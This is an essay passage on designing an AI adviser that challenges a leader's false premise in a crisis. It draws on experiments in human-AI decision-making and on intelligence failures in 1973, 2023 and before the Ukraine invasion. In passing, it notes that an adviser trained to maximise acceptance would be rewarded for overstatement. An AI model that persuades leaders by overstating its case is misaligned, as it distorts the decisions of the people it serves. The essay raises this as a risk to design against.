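In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs meant to stop people accepting an AI's suggestion without thinking. In the experiment, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion, depending on the design.

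| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Think-first designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Picked the right ingredient, all questions** | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| **Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **Followed the AI when it was wrong** | – | 64% | 48% |

The think-first designs undid less than half of the damage from wrong suggestions, and they didn't raise accuracy overall. Judging from the averages, accuracy fell from about 72 to 67 per cent when the AI was right. Participants also rated these designs as more complex. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited most.

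Think-first designs, which ask people to form a judgement before they see the AI's, protect them from trusting it too much. A leader with a false premise needs help with the opposite error, rejecting a correct challenge, and these designs could make that error worse by making her more sceptical of the adviser. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), radiologists who recorded a provisional judgement before they saw the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Recording the judgement didn't lengthen the task.

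Answering before seeing the advice took longer in the alien-medicine puzzles that Swaroop and colleagues set. Under time pressure, people who answered first took 55 seconds per puzzle, compared with 41 for those who saw the advice first, and their accuracy was about the same. But in a group that received advice sometimes before and sometimes after answering, answering first raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55 to 70 per cent among people who tended to copy the AI's mistakes. The others did about as well either way.

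### Doctors working with AI in different orders

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 doctors up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour. A customised version of GPT-4 produced its own diagnosis, compared it with the doctor's and commented on both. Twenty-seven doctors saw the AI's analysis before writing their own answers, and 43 wrote their answers first. The second group's initial answers also showed how well doctors did without AI.

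Doctors' scores improved whether they saw the AI's analysis before or after giving their own answers, and the overall difference between the two orders was too small to be conclusive. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who answered first. Among those who answered first, scores on these items rose in 52 cases after they saw the analysis, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83.

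The order affected the AI too. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases and found that the AI's answer included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases when the AI had received the doctor's answer first, and in 3 per cent when it had not. The doctor's answer sometimes influenced the AI even when its instructions were to disregard it. An AI adviser should therefore write its assessment before it receives the leader's premise.

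In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment that most closely resembles a crisis. They asked 35 clinicians to decide, under time pressure, whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A voice read out the facts of each case. In some cases the screen also summarised the facts as they came in, and in others it added a recommendation once the voice had finished. The AI was simulated, and a quarter of its recommendations were wrong.

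Summaries alone didn't significantly improve the clinicians' decisions. When the AI added a recommendation, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as with no AI. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that a summary may be less likely than a conflicting recommendation to make people question an early decision. An AI adviser that only summarizes the facts for a leader may have the same weakness.

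Their counts also show how rarely a late recommendation changed a wrong answer:

- In 66 decisions, the clinician had already chosen a wrong answer when a correct recommendation appeared. The clinician switched in 15 of them, or 23 per cent.
- In 31 decisions, the clinician had already chosen the right answer when a wrong recommendation appeared. The clinician switched in 2 of them, or 6 per cent.
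- In 134 of the 408 decisions that came with a recommendation, the clinician had answered and moved on before it appeared.

These clinicians told good advice from bad reasonably well, although the numbers are small and some may have changed their minds for other reasons. But most wrong answers did not change after a correct recommendation, and a third of the recommendations came too late for anyone to see them. Earlier recommendations would have reached more people but would have been based on less information.

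In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), an AI listened while 13 Spanish family doctors questioned simulated patients, and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask throughout the consultation. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and they included the right one more often with the AI. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, 55.8 per cent of first diagnoses matched it if the doctors could see it, compared with 38.8 per cent if they could not. That difference could be due to chance. One of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the system.

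| Study | Arrangement | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Swaroop and colleagues, puzzles under time pressure** | No AI | 51% | 44 seconds |
| | AI's advice first | 74% | 41 seconds |
| | Own answer first | 76% | 55 seconds |
| **Everett and colleagues, written cases** | No AI | 75% | – |
| | AI's analysis first | 85% | 10 min 31 s |
| | Own answer first | 82% | 11 min 28 s |
| **Mastrianni and colleagues, trauma cases** | No AI | 55–56% | – |
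| | Summary during the case, recommendation at the end | 64–68% | No clear difference |
| **Cusacovich and colleagues, consultations** | No AI | 62% | – |
| | AI alongside the doctor | 75% | 10.7% longer |

The accuracy figures measure different things, so they can only be compared within a study. In the two studies that compared both orders, the order affected overall accuracy much less than whether people had the AI at all.

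### An order for the headquarters

Showing the prime minister the adviser's verdict first might prevent a false premise from forming, which is easier than removing it later. But the adviser knows least in the first minutes, and if its verdict is wrong, the prime minister may hold on to it just as she would to her own mistake. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people moved further away from an AI's wrong prediction when they had more time.

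A reasonable compromise is for the adviser to begin by listing the rival explanations without a verdict. At 02:01 it could list an attack and an equipment failure, with the observation that would best tell them apart. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes a similar approach, "evaluative AI", in which the system helps people test hypotheses instead of recommending an answer. The trauma experiment suggests that this may not be enough on its own. Once the adviser has good grounds to dispute the premise, it should send an explicit challenge straight away, before more orders go out.

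The headquarters has to log the premise anyway. A staff officer can do this from what the prime minister says, which saves the prime minister time and avoids making her commit to the premise in writing. That may make a leader more willing to change her mind, but this is a guess.

An alternative to having the leader judge the AI's advice is to have a person and an AI judge each case independently, with a second person breaking the tie if they disagree. In *Beyond AI advice* (Berger and colleagues, 2026), this did better than showing people the AI's advice in all ten datasets tested, which included medical diagnosis and spotting misinformation. Berger and colleagues say this is because people can't tell correct advice from incorrect advice well enough.

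A deputy could fill this role for the air force commander who was 85 per cent sure of an attack. After a challenge from the better of his two advisers, the chance that his premise is false is 55 per cent. Suppose the deputy has not heard the commander's view, judges correctly 80 per cent of the time, and makes errors unrelated to the adviser's or the commander's. If the deputy agrees with the adviser, the chance that the premise is false rises to 83 per cent. If the deputy agrees with the commander, it falls to 24 per cent, below the 29 per cent at which the commander should pause. The deputy's opinion would therefore determine whether he should pause, provided the deputy can form one in time and has not spent the past hour hearing about the attack.

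### What explanations add

The simplest challenge is a bare verdict, such as "This may not be an attack". The officer on the *Vincennes* who called out "possible COMAIR" gave his captain little more than that. Adding reasons may not improve the challenge, because in experiments explanations have often failed to help people reject wrong advice.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested AI explanations with hospital clinicians in 13 American states. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of them saw an AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a standard model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points.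 A systematically biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the drop.

Clinicians' accuracy dropped when they used a biased AI model, even though its explanations showed that it was relying on the wrong information. The explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

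Explanations may also add little when the AI is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent when they saw an AI's prediction, and to 88.5 per cent when they also saw an explanation. The additional gain with the explanation was not statistically significant.

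In a newer, more encouraging experiment, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases, either alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 2026).

| GPT-4's output | Change in radiologists' accuracy | Radiologists who followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| **One diagnosis with little or no explanation** | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
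| **Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason** | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| **Step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis** | +12.2 points | 30% |

Part of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning may have come from more accurate advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 per cent when it gave a single diagnosis. When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning no longer made a significant difference. Another analysis, which adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, still favoured step-by-step reasoning.

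Doctors use lists of possible diagnoses to avoid settling on an answer too early, so the result for the list of five is surprising. The radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis far more often when it came first on the list than when it was given alone. A list of possibilities can evidently make a wrong answer look thorough. An adviser that sends a leader five explanations for a blackout could mislead her in the same way, and would also use up her time.

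Reasoning probably helps most when readers can check it against something they can see or already know. A radiologist, for example, can spot a wrong step by looking at the scan. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing doctors the model's reasoning did not reduce the harm from biased answers, perhaps because few doctors know these diseases well enough to find the mistake. A prime minister knows even less about transformers, so the useful part of an explanation for her is a fact that someone else can check quickly.

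### Evidence that separates the rival premises

Under Bayes' rule, the best fact to cite is one that is much more likely if the premise is false than if it is true. The table uses invented estimates for the blackout to show how much each observation alone should change the view of a commander who starts out thinking there is a 15 per cent chance that the premise is false.

| Observation | Chance of seeing it after an attack | Chance of seeing it after an accident | Doubt about the attack afterwards |
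|---|---|---|---|
| **The whole north has lost power** | 100% | 100% | 15% |
| **A second substation has failed** | 60% | 50% | 13% |
| **The logs show no intrusion** | 80% | 95% | 17% |
| **A transformer began overheating 40 minutes before the outage** | 5% | 35% | 55% |

The clean logs are very weak evidence of an accident, though they sound strong, because a skilled attacker would probably leave no trace. Only the overheating transformer justifies a pause, and a message that gave all four observations equal space would make that easy to miss.

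None of the experiments above tested a challenge built around a single piece of evidence, so this advice rests on the mathematics and the shortage of time. The estimates can also be wrong. If the neighbour knows how to overheat a transformer remotely, the 5 per cent estimate is far too low, and the commander's engineers should be able to tell him so.

### Stating the adviser's confidence

Telling people how reliable an AI was made little difference in the age-guessing experiment by Kovach and colleagues, and stating the AI's confidence may not help either. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants who were shown the AI's confidence level whenever it was uncertain performed no better than those who saw only the explanation.

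Seeing a number can also shift people's estimates towards it, regardless of its quality. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists moved towards the AI's estimate whether this made their own estimate better or worse.

The stated chance that a challenge is right should therefore come from the adviser's tested record. "In tests, 11 out of 20 challenges like this one were right" means the same as 55 per cent, but makes it clearer to the leader that the other nine were wrong. This choice of wording is a matter of judgement. The headquarters would have to recalculate the figure when conditions change, because the same adviser is right less often on a routine watch.

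The message should also leave room for the answer "we don't know yet". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment with more than 800 people in which AI advice cut the share of "I don't know" answers by about 30 percentage points, with or without stakes. Accuracy also fell, by 17 points without stakes and 11 points with them. A prime minister who is certain the blackout was an attack, and then reads that it may be an accident, could become just as certain that it was an accident. At 02:18 the right conclusion may be that nobody knows the cause and that five minutes on the phone could settle it.

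### Language models as devil's advocates

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model that argues against a view improves a group's decisions. In the study, 350 people in 120 small groups predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person made a prediction, saw one from an AI model called RiskComp, and discussed the case with the group by text chat. The researchers had deliberately trained RiskComp on biased data, and it did worst on Black defendants with few earlier offences.

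In 96 of the groups, GPT-3.5 played devil's advocate against either RiskComp's prediction or the group's initial majority view. In some groups it posted three critiques of fewer than 20 words each at the start, and in others it replied to people throughout the discussion.

| What the devil's advocate did | Effect compared with groups that had none |
|---|---|
| **Argued against RiskComp throughout** | Accuracy rose by 0.135 standard deviations |
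| **Posted critiques of RiskComp at the start** | Groups may have followed its correct predictions slightly more often |
| **Argued against the majority, in either style** | No significant effect |

If groups were right about 60 per cent of the time, a rise of 0.135 standard deviations is roughly 7 percentage points. The result only just reached statistical significance, and with four designs there was a fair chance that one would reach it by luck. The gain came mainly from cases like those in RiskComp's training data. No design significantly reduced how often groups followed RiskComp when it was wrong.

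Challenging a leader's premise is more like arguing with the majority than arguing with RiskComp, so the experiment's results are discouraging for an AI adviser. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the model's arguments may have been unconvincing, or that criticism of the group's own view may have made people less willing to talk. However, GPT-3.5 could only argue about facts that everyone in the group already had about each defendant, while an adviser that has read the grid's records can tell the leader something new.

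Participants didn't enjoy the arrangement that worked best, in which the devil's advocate argued against RiskComp throughout. They gave their own performance the lowest ratings, and rated their teammates' information as less useful than groups without a devil's advocate did. A headquarters that chose its adviser by user satisfaction might therefore reject the only version that improved decisions. Participants were also quick to ignore a devil's advocate that repeated itself.

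Later studies put the model into groups where one person has less power than the rest. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) quotes a junior participant who felt less isolated because "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another doubted that the AI was worth the mental effort if it didn't change the decision.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compares two ways of helping a junior member who disagrees with the majority. In one, GPT-4o produced its own arguments against the majority. In the other, the junior member could send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as if they were its own. The model's own arguments improved the group's atmosphere, but passing on the junior member's views anonymously often left people feeling less safe and less satisfied. An AI adviser may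 therefore not be a good way to pass on a nervous officer's doubts.

### Persuasive wording

Better writing could also lead decision-makers to accept wrong challenges. Chiang and colleagues cite an experiment in which an opinionated language model influenced what people wrote with its help, and in some cases what they believed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent, assured language can convey more confidence than an answer deserves, but it found no study that tested this directly among clinicians. Spitzer and colleagues' results suggest that presentation might have this effect, because people accepted wrong answers far more often when they saw a well-argued list of five diagnoses.

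Whether persuasive wording is worth having depends on the adviser. Suppose a new style makes a commander 20 percentage points more likely to accept any challenge, right or wrong. As before, acting on a false premise loses 10 units and pausing on a true one loses 4. Over 1,000 decisions in a crisis:

- **The adviser with a 10 per cent false-challenge rate** makes 105 correct challenges and 85 wrong ones. The new style leads the commander to accept 21 more of the correct ones, which saves 210 units, and 17 more of the wrong ones, which loses 68.
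- **The adviser with a 40 per cent false-challenge rate** makes 105 correct challenges and 340 wrong ones. The new style still saves 210 units, but it leads the commander to accept 68 more wrong challenges, which loses 272.

The same change in style helps the commander with one adviser and harms him with the other. A better aim is wording that raises acceptance of correct challenges more than it raises acceptance of wrong ones. To test a style for this, testers have to use it for both correct and wrong challenges and compare how often leaders accept each. Developers should not train the adviser to maximise acceptance, since that would reward whatever persuades the leader, including overstatement.

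### A sample challenge

It is 02:18. The prime minister believes that the neighbour has attacked the grid, and the strike on the radars is due at 02:30. A poor challenge might read:

> Alert: The current assessment may not reflect all available data. Telemetry shows several anomalies, including thermal readings at one site, that may be inconsistent with hostile action. Other possible explanations include equipment failure, operator error, severe weather, domestic sabotage or a combination of these. Hostile action remains possible. Confidence is moderate. Decision-makers may wish to seek more information before proceeding.

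Everything in this message may be true. But the prime minister would have to work out for herself which belief is in doubt, why it matters to the strike and what to do about it. A better version is slightly longer, at about 90 words:

> The strike assumes that the neighbour attacked the grid, but the blackout may have been an accident. A transformer at the northern substation began overheating at 01:20, 40 minutes before the power failed, which points to a breakdown that spread through the grid. The cause is still uncertain. In tests, 11 out of 20 challenges like this one were right. The fastest check is to telephone the substation's duty engineer and ask what failed first, which would take about 5 minutes. The strike launches at 02:30, in 12 minutes, so the call would need to start by 02:24 to get the answer in time.

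At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, she could read this in under 25 seconds. GPT-4's step-by-step explanations in the radiology experiment averaged 189 words and would take about twice as long to read. Experiments support only some of the choices in the better version, and all of those experiments were done in other settings.

| Part of the message | Evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
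| **The premise and an explicit challenge to it** | Trauma clinicians did better than with no AI when they had a recommendation as well as a summary | Tying the premise to the strike, and not to the prime minister, should make it easier for her to back down |
| **The contrary evidence** | Mixed: reasoning helped radiologists, but explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased model | One fact that separates the premises is better than several that don't |
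| **One rival reading** | Radiologists with a list of five diagnoses followed wrong advice more often | One rival is enough if it is clearly the likeliest |
| **The confidence** | Stated confidence and accuracy made little difference in experiments | She needs it to weigh the risks, and a tested record is more honest than "moderate" |
| **The fastest check** | Independent second judgements beat ordinary AI advice in ten datasets | A telephone call to an engineer works in a similar way |
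| **The time left** | A third of the trauma recommendations came too late | A deadline for the call will prompt her to make it |

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) uses similar instructions for a model playing devil's advocate. In no more than 75 words, the model has to state the group's current consensus, offer one alternative and keep to the facts. It also has to challenge the group "gently but clearly", which is good advice for writing to a prime minister.

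The adviser should send this message once. If the leader rejects it, the adviser should send a second only with new evidence, such as the engineer's answer or another transformer reading. If new evidence supports the attack instead, the adviser should withdraw the challenge just as plainly, so that the leader doesn't spend the last minutes before the strike on a doubt that no longer has any basis.

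## Giving dissent standing in the chain of command

A good challenge still fails if an officer decides that the prime minister doesn't need to see it. Inquiries into surprise attacks often find that somebody had the right answer beforehand but it never reached the top. This evidence concerns human advisers and comes mostly from disasters, but it is the best guide to whether a doubt about a premise will reach a leader who could act on it.

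### Israel in October 1973

On 5 October 1973, Israeli military intelligence still rated the probability of war as "low" or "lower than low". At half past four the next morning, on Yom Kippur, it warned that war would begin at six that evening. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about two in the afternoon.

The Agranat Commission (1974), the inquiry that Israel's cabinet set up in November 1973, traced the mistake to a premise that officers called "the conception". They believed that Egypt would not go to war until its air force could strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the main airfields, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. Egypt had no such air force, so they concluded that there would be no war. This reasoning assumed that Egypt would fight only if it could win. Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression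 of Dissenting Views*, point out that President Anwar Sadat instead meant to trap Israel in a war it couldn't sustain and force it to negotiate over the Sinai peninsula.

Military intelligence could fit almost any evidence into its premise. It explained the Egyptian troops along the Suez Canal as an exercise and the Syrian deployment as defensive. Major General Eli Zeira, the director of military intelligence, later argued that Egypt had massed troops for drills in 1971, 1972 and May 1973, and that an officer who sees this a fourth time takes it "as data of a drill" (The Times of Israel, *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*). Three build-ups without a war do make a fourth less alarming, but the commission noted that the October 1973 deployment was unprecedented in its size and in the way the forces faced the front.

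Many people disagreed with Zeira, and their warnings stopped at different levels. Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov, an intelligence officer in Southern Command, gave his superior, Lieutenant Colonel David Gedalia, documents on Egypt's war preparations on 1 and 3 October, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. Histories of the war say that Gedalia did not send them on. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* describes another intelligence officer who was reprimanded for warning that Syria would attack. By 5 October, five of the six senior analysts covering Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely, but the leaders who read their department's estimates did not know that.

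Even senior officials withheld information. Zvi Zamir, the head of the foreign intelligence service Mossad, said that information did not go to the prime minister, Golda Meir, because officials were still arguing over whether to expect war or an exercise. "We didn't want to give the Prime Minister an incomplete report," he said in testimony reported by Israel National News. The army's chief of staff, Lieutenant General David Elazar, told the commission that military intelligence had orders to send him its assessments, not the news behind them. He called its failure to pass on a credible source's warning of war "a lack of common sense", not formal misconduct (Ynetnews published the exchange). A correct challenge could therefore fail to reach a decision-maker without anyone breaking a rule.

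Israeli leaders also took false comfort from the silence of secret listening devices in Egypt, which officials called the "special means". Israel Hayom's *IDF 'special devices' in Egypt turned off before 1973 war, documents show* reports that the officer in charge of collection repeatedly asked Zeira to activate them, and Zeira refused. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2014), Elazar and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, believed that the devices were on and had picked up nothing useful. If an AI adviser gave no warning because someone had switched it off or cut it off from a feed, a leader would be falsely reassured in the same way.

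The commission's main institutional finding was that only one body in the country evaluated intelligence, so the chief of staff, the ministers and the prime minister received only one estimate. Its proposed remedies, listed in Roll's *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* (2025), included an intelligence adviser to the prime minister from outside the army and new or stronger analysis units in Mossad and the foreign ministry. Most of these changes did not last, because military intelligence resisted them and politicians had little interest. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* criticizes the commission's diagnosis, noting that one commissioner had recommended competing intelligence chiefs ten years earlier and arguing that the commission was biased in focusing on Zeira and his deputy.

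Meir changed course within hours of receiving the warning. The commission praised her for ordering full mobilisation that morning despite strong political reasons against it. This suggests the obstacle was below her in the chain of command, although by then she no longer had to overrule her intelligence chief.

### The devil's advocate and the sergeant in 2023

After the 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence created a unit to argue against its own assessments. The unit's name, Ipcha Mistabra, is a Talmudic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely". The unit still existed in 2023, when Israeli leaders believed that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, wanted quiet and economic gains and could not mount a large invasion. Hamas invaded on 7 October 2023, and more than 1,200 people died.

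Hanauer and Connell, Lawfare and The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* describe some of the warnings that had been arriving for months.

| When | Warning | Who received it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **For months** | Border sentries report people with maps studying the fence and digging near it, more and more often | Their superiors | They are farmers; a commander threatens one sentry with court-martial for talking "nonsense" |
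| **July** | A junior intelligence officer writes that Hamas intends a massacre in the border communities | Her commanders | No known action |
| **Early September** | Analysts say that attempts to breach the fence show Hamas is willing to escalate | Senior officers responsible for Gaza | "It's not going to happen" |
| **21–27 September** | The head of the devil's advocate unit argues four times that Hamas will soon start a confrontation | By his account, all senior decision-makers | No known action |
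| **Late September or early October** | Sergeant "V" of Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, writes that Hamas has rehearsed its attack plan | The Gaza Division's intelligence chief and other senior intelligence officers | A lieutenant colonel replies to her warnings: "It sounds imaginary to me" |
| **Night of 6–7 October** | Dozens of Hamas members activate Israeli SIM cards | The chief of staff and other commanders | The chief of staff orders a sceptical review, but no general alarm follows |

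Hanauer and Connell call that last order, which came about three hours before the attack, the first known request by a senior leader for an alternative analysis of Gaza. According to Israel National News, a later review team reported that the head of military intelligence had rejected a request for an assessment meeting after the SIM cards came on.

Most warnings from junior personnel got no further than the middle ranks. Unit 8200 circulated some of them by email, so analysts elsewhere did not see them. The plan that Sergeant V recognised was a real Hamas document, code-named "Jericho Wall", which Israel had obtained but her superiors considered aspirational. Ynetnews reports that the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, first heard of it two weeks after the war began. The head of operations was never briefed on it, according to its article *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct.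 7 plan*.

The head of the devil's advocate unit did have access. He sent his two notes to military and political leaders and repeated his argument in front of the head of military intelligence. However, this account comes from an Israeli television channel's report of a letter he wrote that December, after the attack. His prediction was also less specific than it seems in hindsight. He expected a confrontation because Israel was moving closer to Saudi Arabia and Hamas's rival, the Palestinian Authority, was recovering. That argument was about Hamas's motives, not the scale or date of an invasion.

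According to Hanauer and Connell, the unit consisted of one civilian and a few reservists who worked apart from the other analysts. They think this isolation made the unit's work better but easier to ignore. It may also have prevented a strong challenge, because the devil's advocate could reach the leaders but argued from regional politics, and the sergeant and sentries who had evidence from the fence could not reach them.

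Better routing might still not have been enough. In *50 years and one day*, Milshtein (2026) quotes the historian Uri Bar-Joseph as saying that many people in military intelligence warned of war in 1973, whereas most of the directorate was wrong in 2023. Roll adds that the domestic security service, Shin Bet, shared responsibility for assessing Gaza. Israel therefore had something like the second opinion the Agranat Commission had wanted, but it rested on the same premise.

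The record is still incomplete. Bob's *New IDF probe reveals failures in five Oct. 7 investigations* reports that a review found five of the army's own investigations need to be redone. The first investigations also left out how the army had handled reports of Hamas's attack plans since 2018. The army appointed a panel to examine this, according to The Times of Israel's *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF’s handling of intel on Hamas attack*. Israel has not yet had a state commission of inquiry. A bill to create one passed an initial vote by 65 to 50 on 25 November 2026 and needs three more readings, according to The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026).

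### American warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

In October 2021, American intelligence and military chiefs told President Joe Biden that Russia was preparing a large-scale invasion of Ukraine. Moscow had massed troops near the border that spring and then pulled many of them back, so the new buildup could easily have looked like a bluff. According to the Washington Post's *Road to war* (2022), Biden's government responded to the warning by sending the director of the CIA to Moscow, sharing unusually detailed intelligence with allies, preparing sanctions and making some of its intelligence public. The warning changed American policy, but Russia still invaded on 24 February 2022.

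This challenge was easier to accept than the ones Israel's leaders missed. The intelligence chiefs themselves brought it to the president, and he had four months to respond. He also had little to reverse, and preparing sanctions against an invasion that never comes risks far less than recalling a strike.

France and Germany could see the same build-up but doubted that Vladimir Putin would invade. General Thierry Burkhard, the chief of the French defence staff, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that the Americans had been right. His own services had thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous" cost and that Russia had other options. Like the Israeli conception of 1973, this was a premise about what a sensible enemy would do. Some allies also remembered the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003, and Washington could not show them all its sources. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr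 Zelensky, played down the danger in public partly because talk of imminent war was hurting the economy.

Under Bayes' rule, an adviser with a bad record should get less weight, but only on the kind of question the record covers. American intelligence agencies correctly predicted that Russia would invade Ukraine, then wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days. A headquarters should therefore track how often its AI adviser is right about each kind of premise separately, such as what caused a blackout or what a neighbouring country intends.

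### Assigned and sincere dissent

Experiments suggest that groups respond differently to someone whose job is to disagree, like Israel's devil's advocate, than to someone who disagrees because of what she has seen, like Sergeant V.

Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers (2001) compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone argued the same position as an assigned devil's advocate. The advocate's real opinion matched the assigned position in some groups, opposed it in others, and was unknown to the group in the rest. Sincere dissent led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the three kinds of devil's advocate. The assigned role weakened the argument's effect even when the advocate believed the argument. In a related experiment published the same year, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate prompted people to think of further support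 for the view they already held.

Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey (2002) found a similar pattern among 201 employees and managers working in groups of three. Groups whose members really disagreed were less biased in the information they looked for than groups that used a devil's advocate. These experiments measured how people thought and what information they looked for. They didn't test whether a leader gives up a false premise with only minutes to decide, so their evidence on that question is relevant but indirect.

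There is a good case that leaders will discount an AI ordered to dissent, since it would object whatever the evidence. A sincere human dissenter can also show conviction by taking a personal risk, as the sergeant did when she kept writing after her superiors called her warnings imaginary. An AI can't do the same because it has no career to risk. It fits this view that the language-model devil's advocate described in the previous section had no significant effect when it argued against a group's majority, though its arguments may simply have been weak.

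Leaders, however, accept readings from many instruments without asking whether the instruments are sincere. A smoke alarm is worth heeding because it rarely sounds when there is no fire. An AI adviser that challenges only when the evidence crosses a tested threshold is informative for the same reason, and a leader can't dismiss it as an ambitious rival. If it cites an overheated transformer, an engineer can check the transformer, whatever the leader thinks of the adviser's motives.

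The second argument is stronger, but only for an adviser whose dissent depends on the evidence. Suppose the better of the commander's two advisers challenges 70 per cent of false premises and 10 per cent of true ones. It is then ordered to challenge a random 30 per cent of all premises as well, to keep people alert. If the commander can't tell these extra challenges from the others, the adviser will appear to dispute 79 per cent of false premises and 37 per cent of true ones. A challenge should then raise the commander's estimate that the premise is false from 15 per cent to only 27 per cent, instead of 55 per cent, and 27 per cent is too low to justify a pause.

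That is another reason to send a routine opposing case only to the staff. Nemeth's experiments did not test a machine dissenter with a measured record, so it is unknown whether leaders would take one more seriously than an assigned devil's advocate.

### The US Army's red-team school

The US Army tried to teach dissent as a skill. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, commanders looked back at assumptions that had failed, such as their confidence in the Iraqi security forces. In 2004 the army founded the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, to train planners to test their own reasoning. Within a decade, many of the large headquarters that run American operations had red teams, according to Gerber, who served on one.

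The army stopped funding the school in October 2021 and moved its $2.5 million elsewhere. *Maximize Your Returns* (Oren, 2026) reports that a September 2024 search of army records found 235 positions for trained red-team members across the active army, National Guard and reserve. The army's main planning manual mentions red teaming ten times in more than 400 pages.

Gerber's own experience helps explain the decline. In 2013, her team at Central Command, which covers the Middle East, disputed the command's premises that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after foreign troops left and that the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, would soon fall. The Afghan forces collapsed in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024. The planners had acknowledged at the time that either premise could be wrong, but nothing obliged them to show the commander the alternatives, and they could not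 write a contingency plan without an order. Their response shows that planners can agree with a challenge and still leave the plan unchanged. Gerber chose these two successes from her own team's work, however, so they don't show how often the team was wrong.

Some people think AI makes the school unnecessary. *On Red Team's Closure*, a blog post by logos52, a graduate of the programme, argues that its methods had become too slow. According to the post, language models can now produce dozens of good red-team critiques in minutes, but judgement about which ones matter is scarce. Oren replies that AI isn't ready to work alone, and cites a Marine Corps trial in which ChatGPT, playing the red team in a wargame, gave sound early advice but followed no coherent strategy. An account of that trial appeared in July 2023, so the trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

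Central Command's experience is a better objection. Its red team raised plenty of challenges, but no commander had to hear them, and an AI that wrote fifty more would only add to the alert burden. AI could reasonably take over much of the work of finding weak assumptions, but someone with standing still has to choose the few that matter and get the commander to answer them.

### Who receives the challenge and who can stop it

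Sending every challenge through the staff can filter out some mistaken ones, because officers may know that a sensor is broken or that an engineer has already ruled out an accident. Zamir's worry about giving a prime minister an incomplete report was reasonable. But each person in the chain can also stop a correct challenge.

Suppose a challenge has to pass three officers to reach the air force commander, and each forwards 70 per cent of correct challenges and 40 per cent of wrong ones. About 34 per cent of the correct challenges and 6 per cent of the wrong ones will reach him. The table shows the effect over 1,000 crisis decisions, compared with having no adviser. It uses the same costs as before and assumes the commander pauses for every challenge he receives.

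| Adviser | Challenges go straight to the commander | Challenges pass through three officers |
|---|---|---|
| **10% false-challenge rate** | 710 units saved | 338 units saved |
| **40% false-challenge rate** | 310 units lost | 273 units saved |

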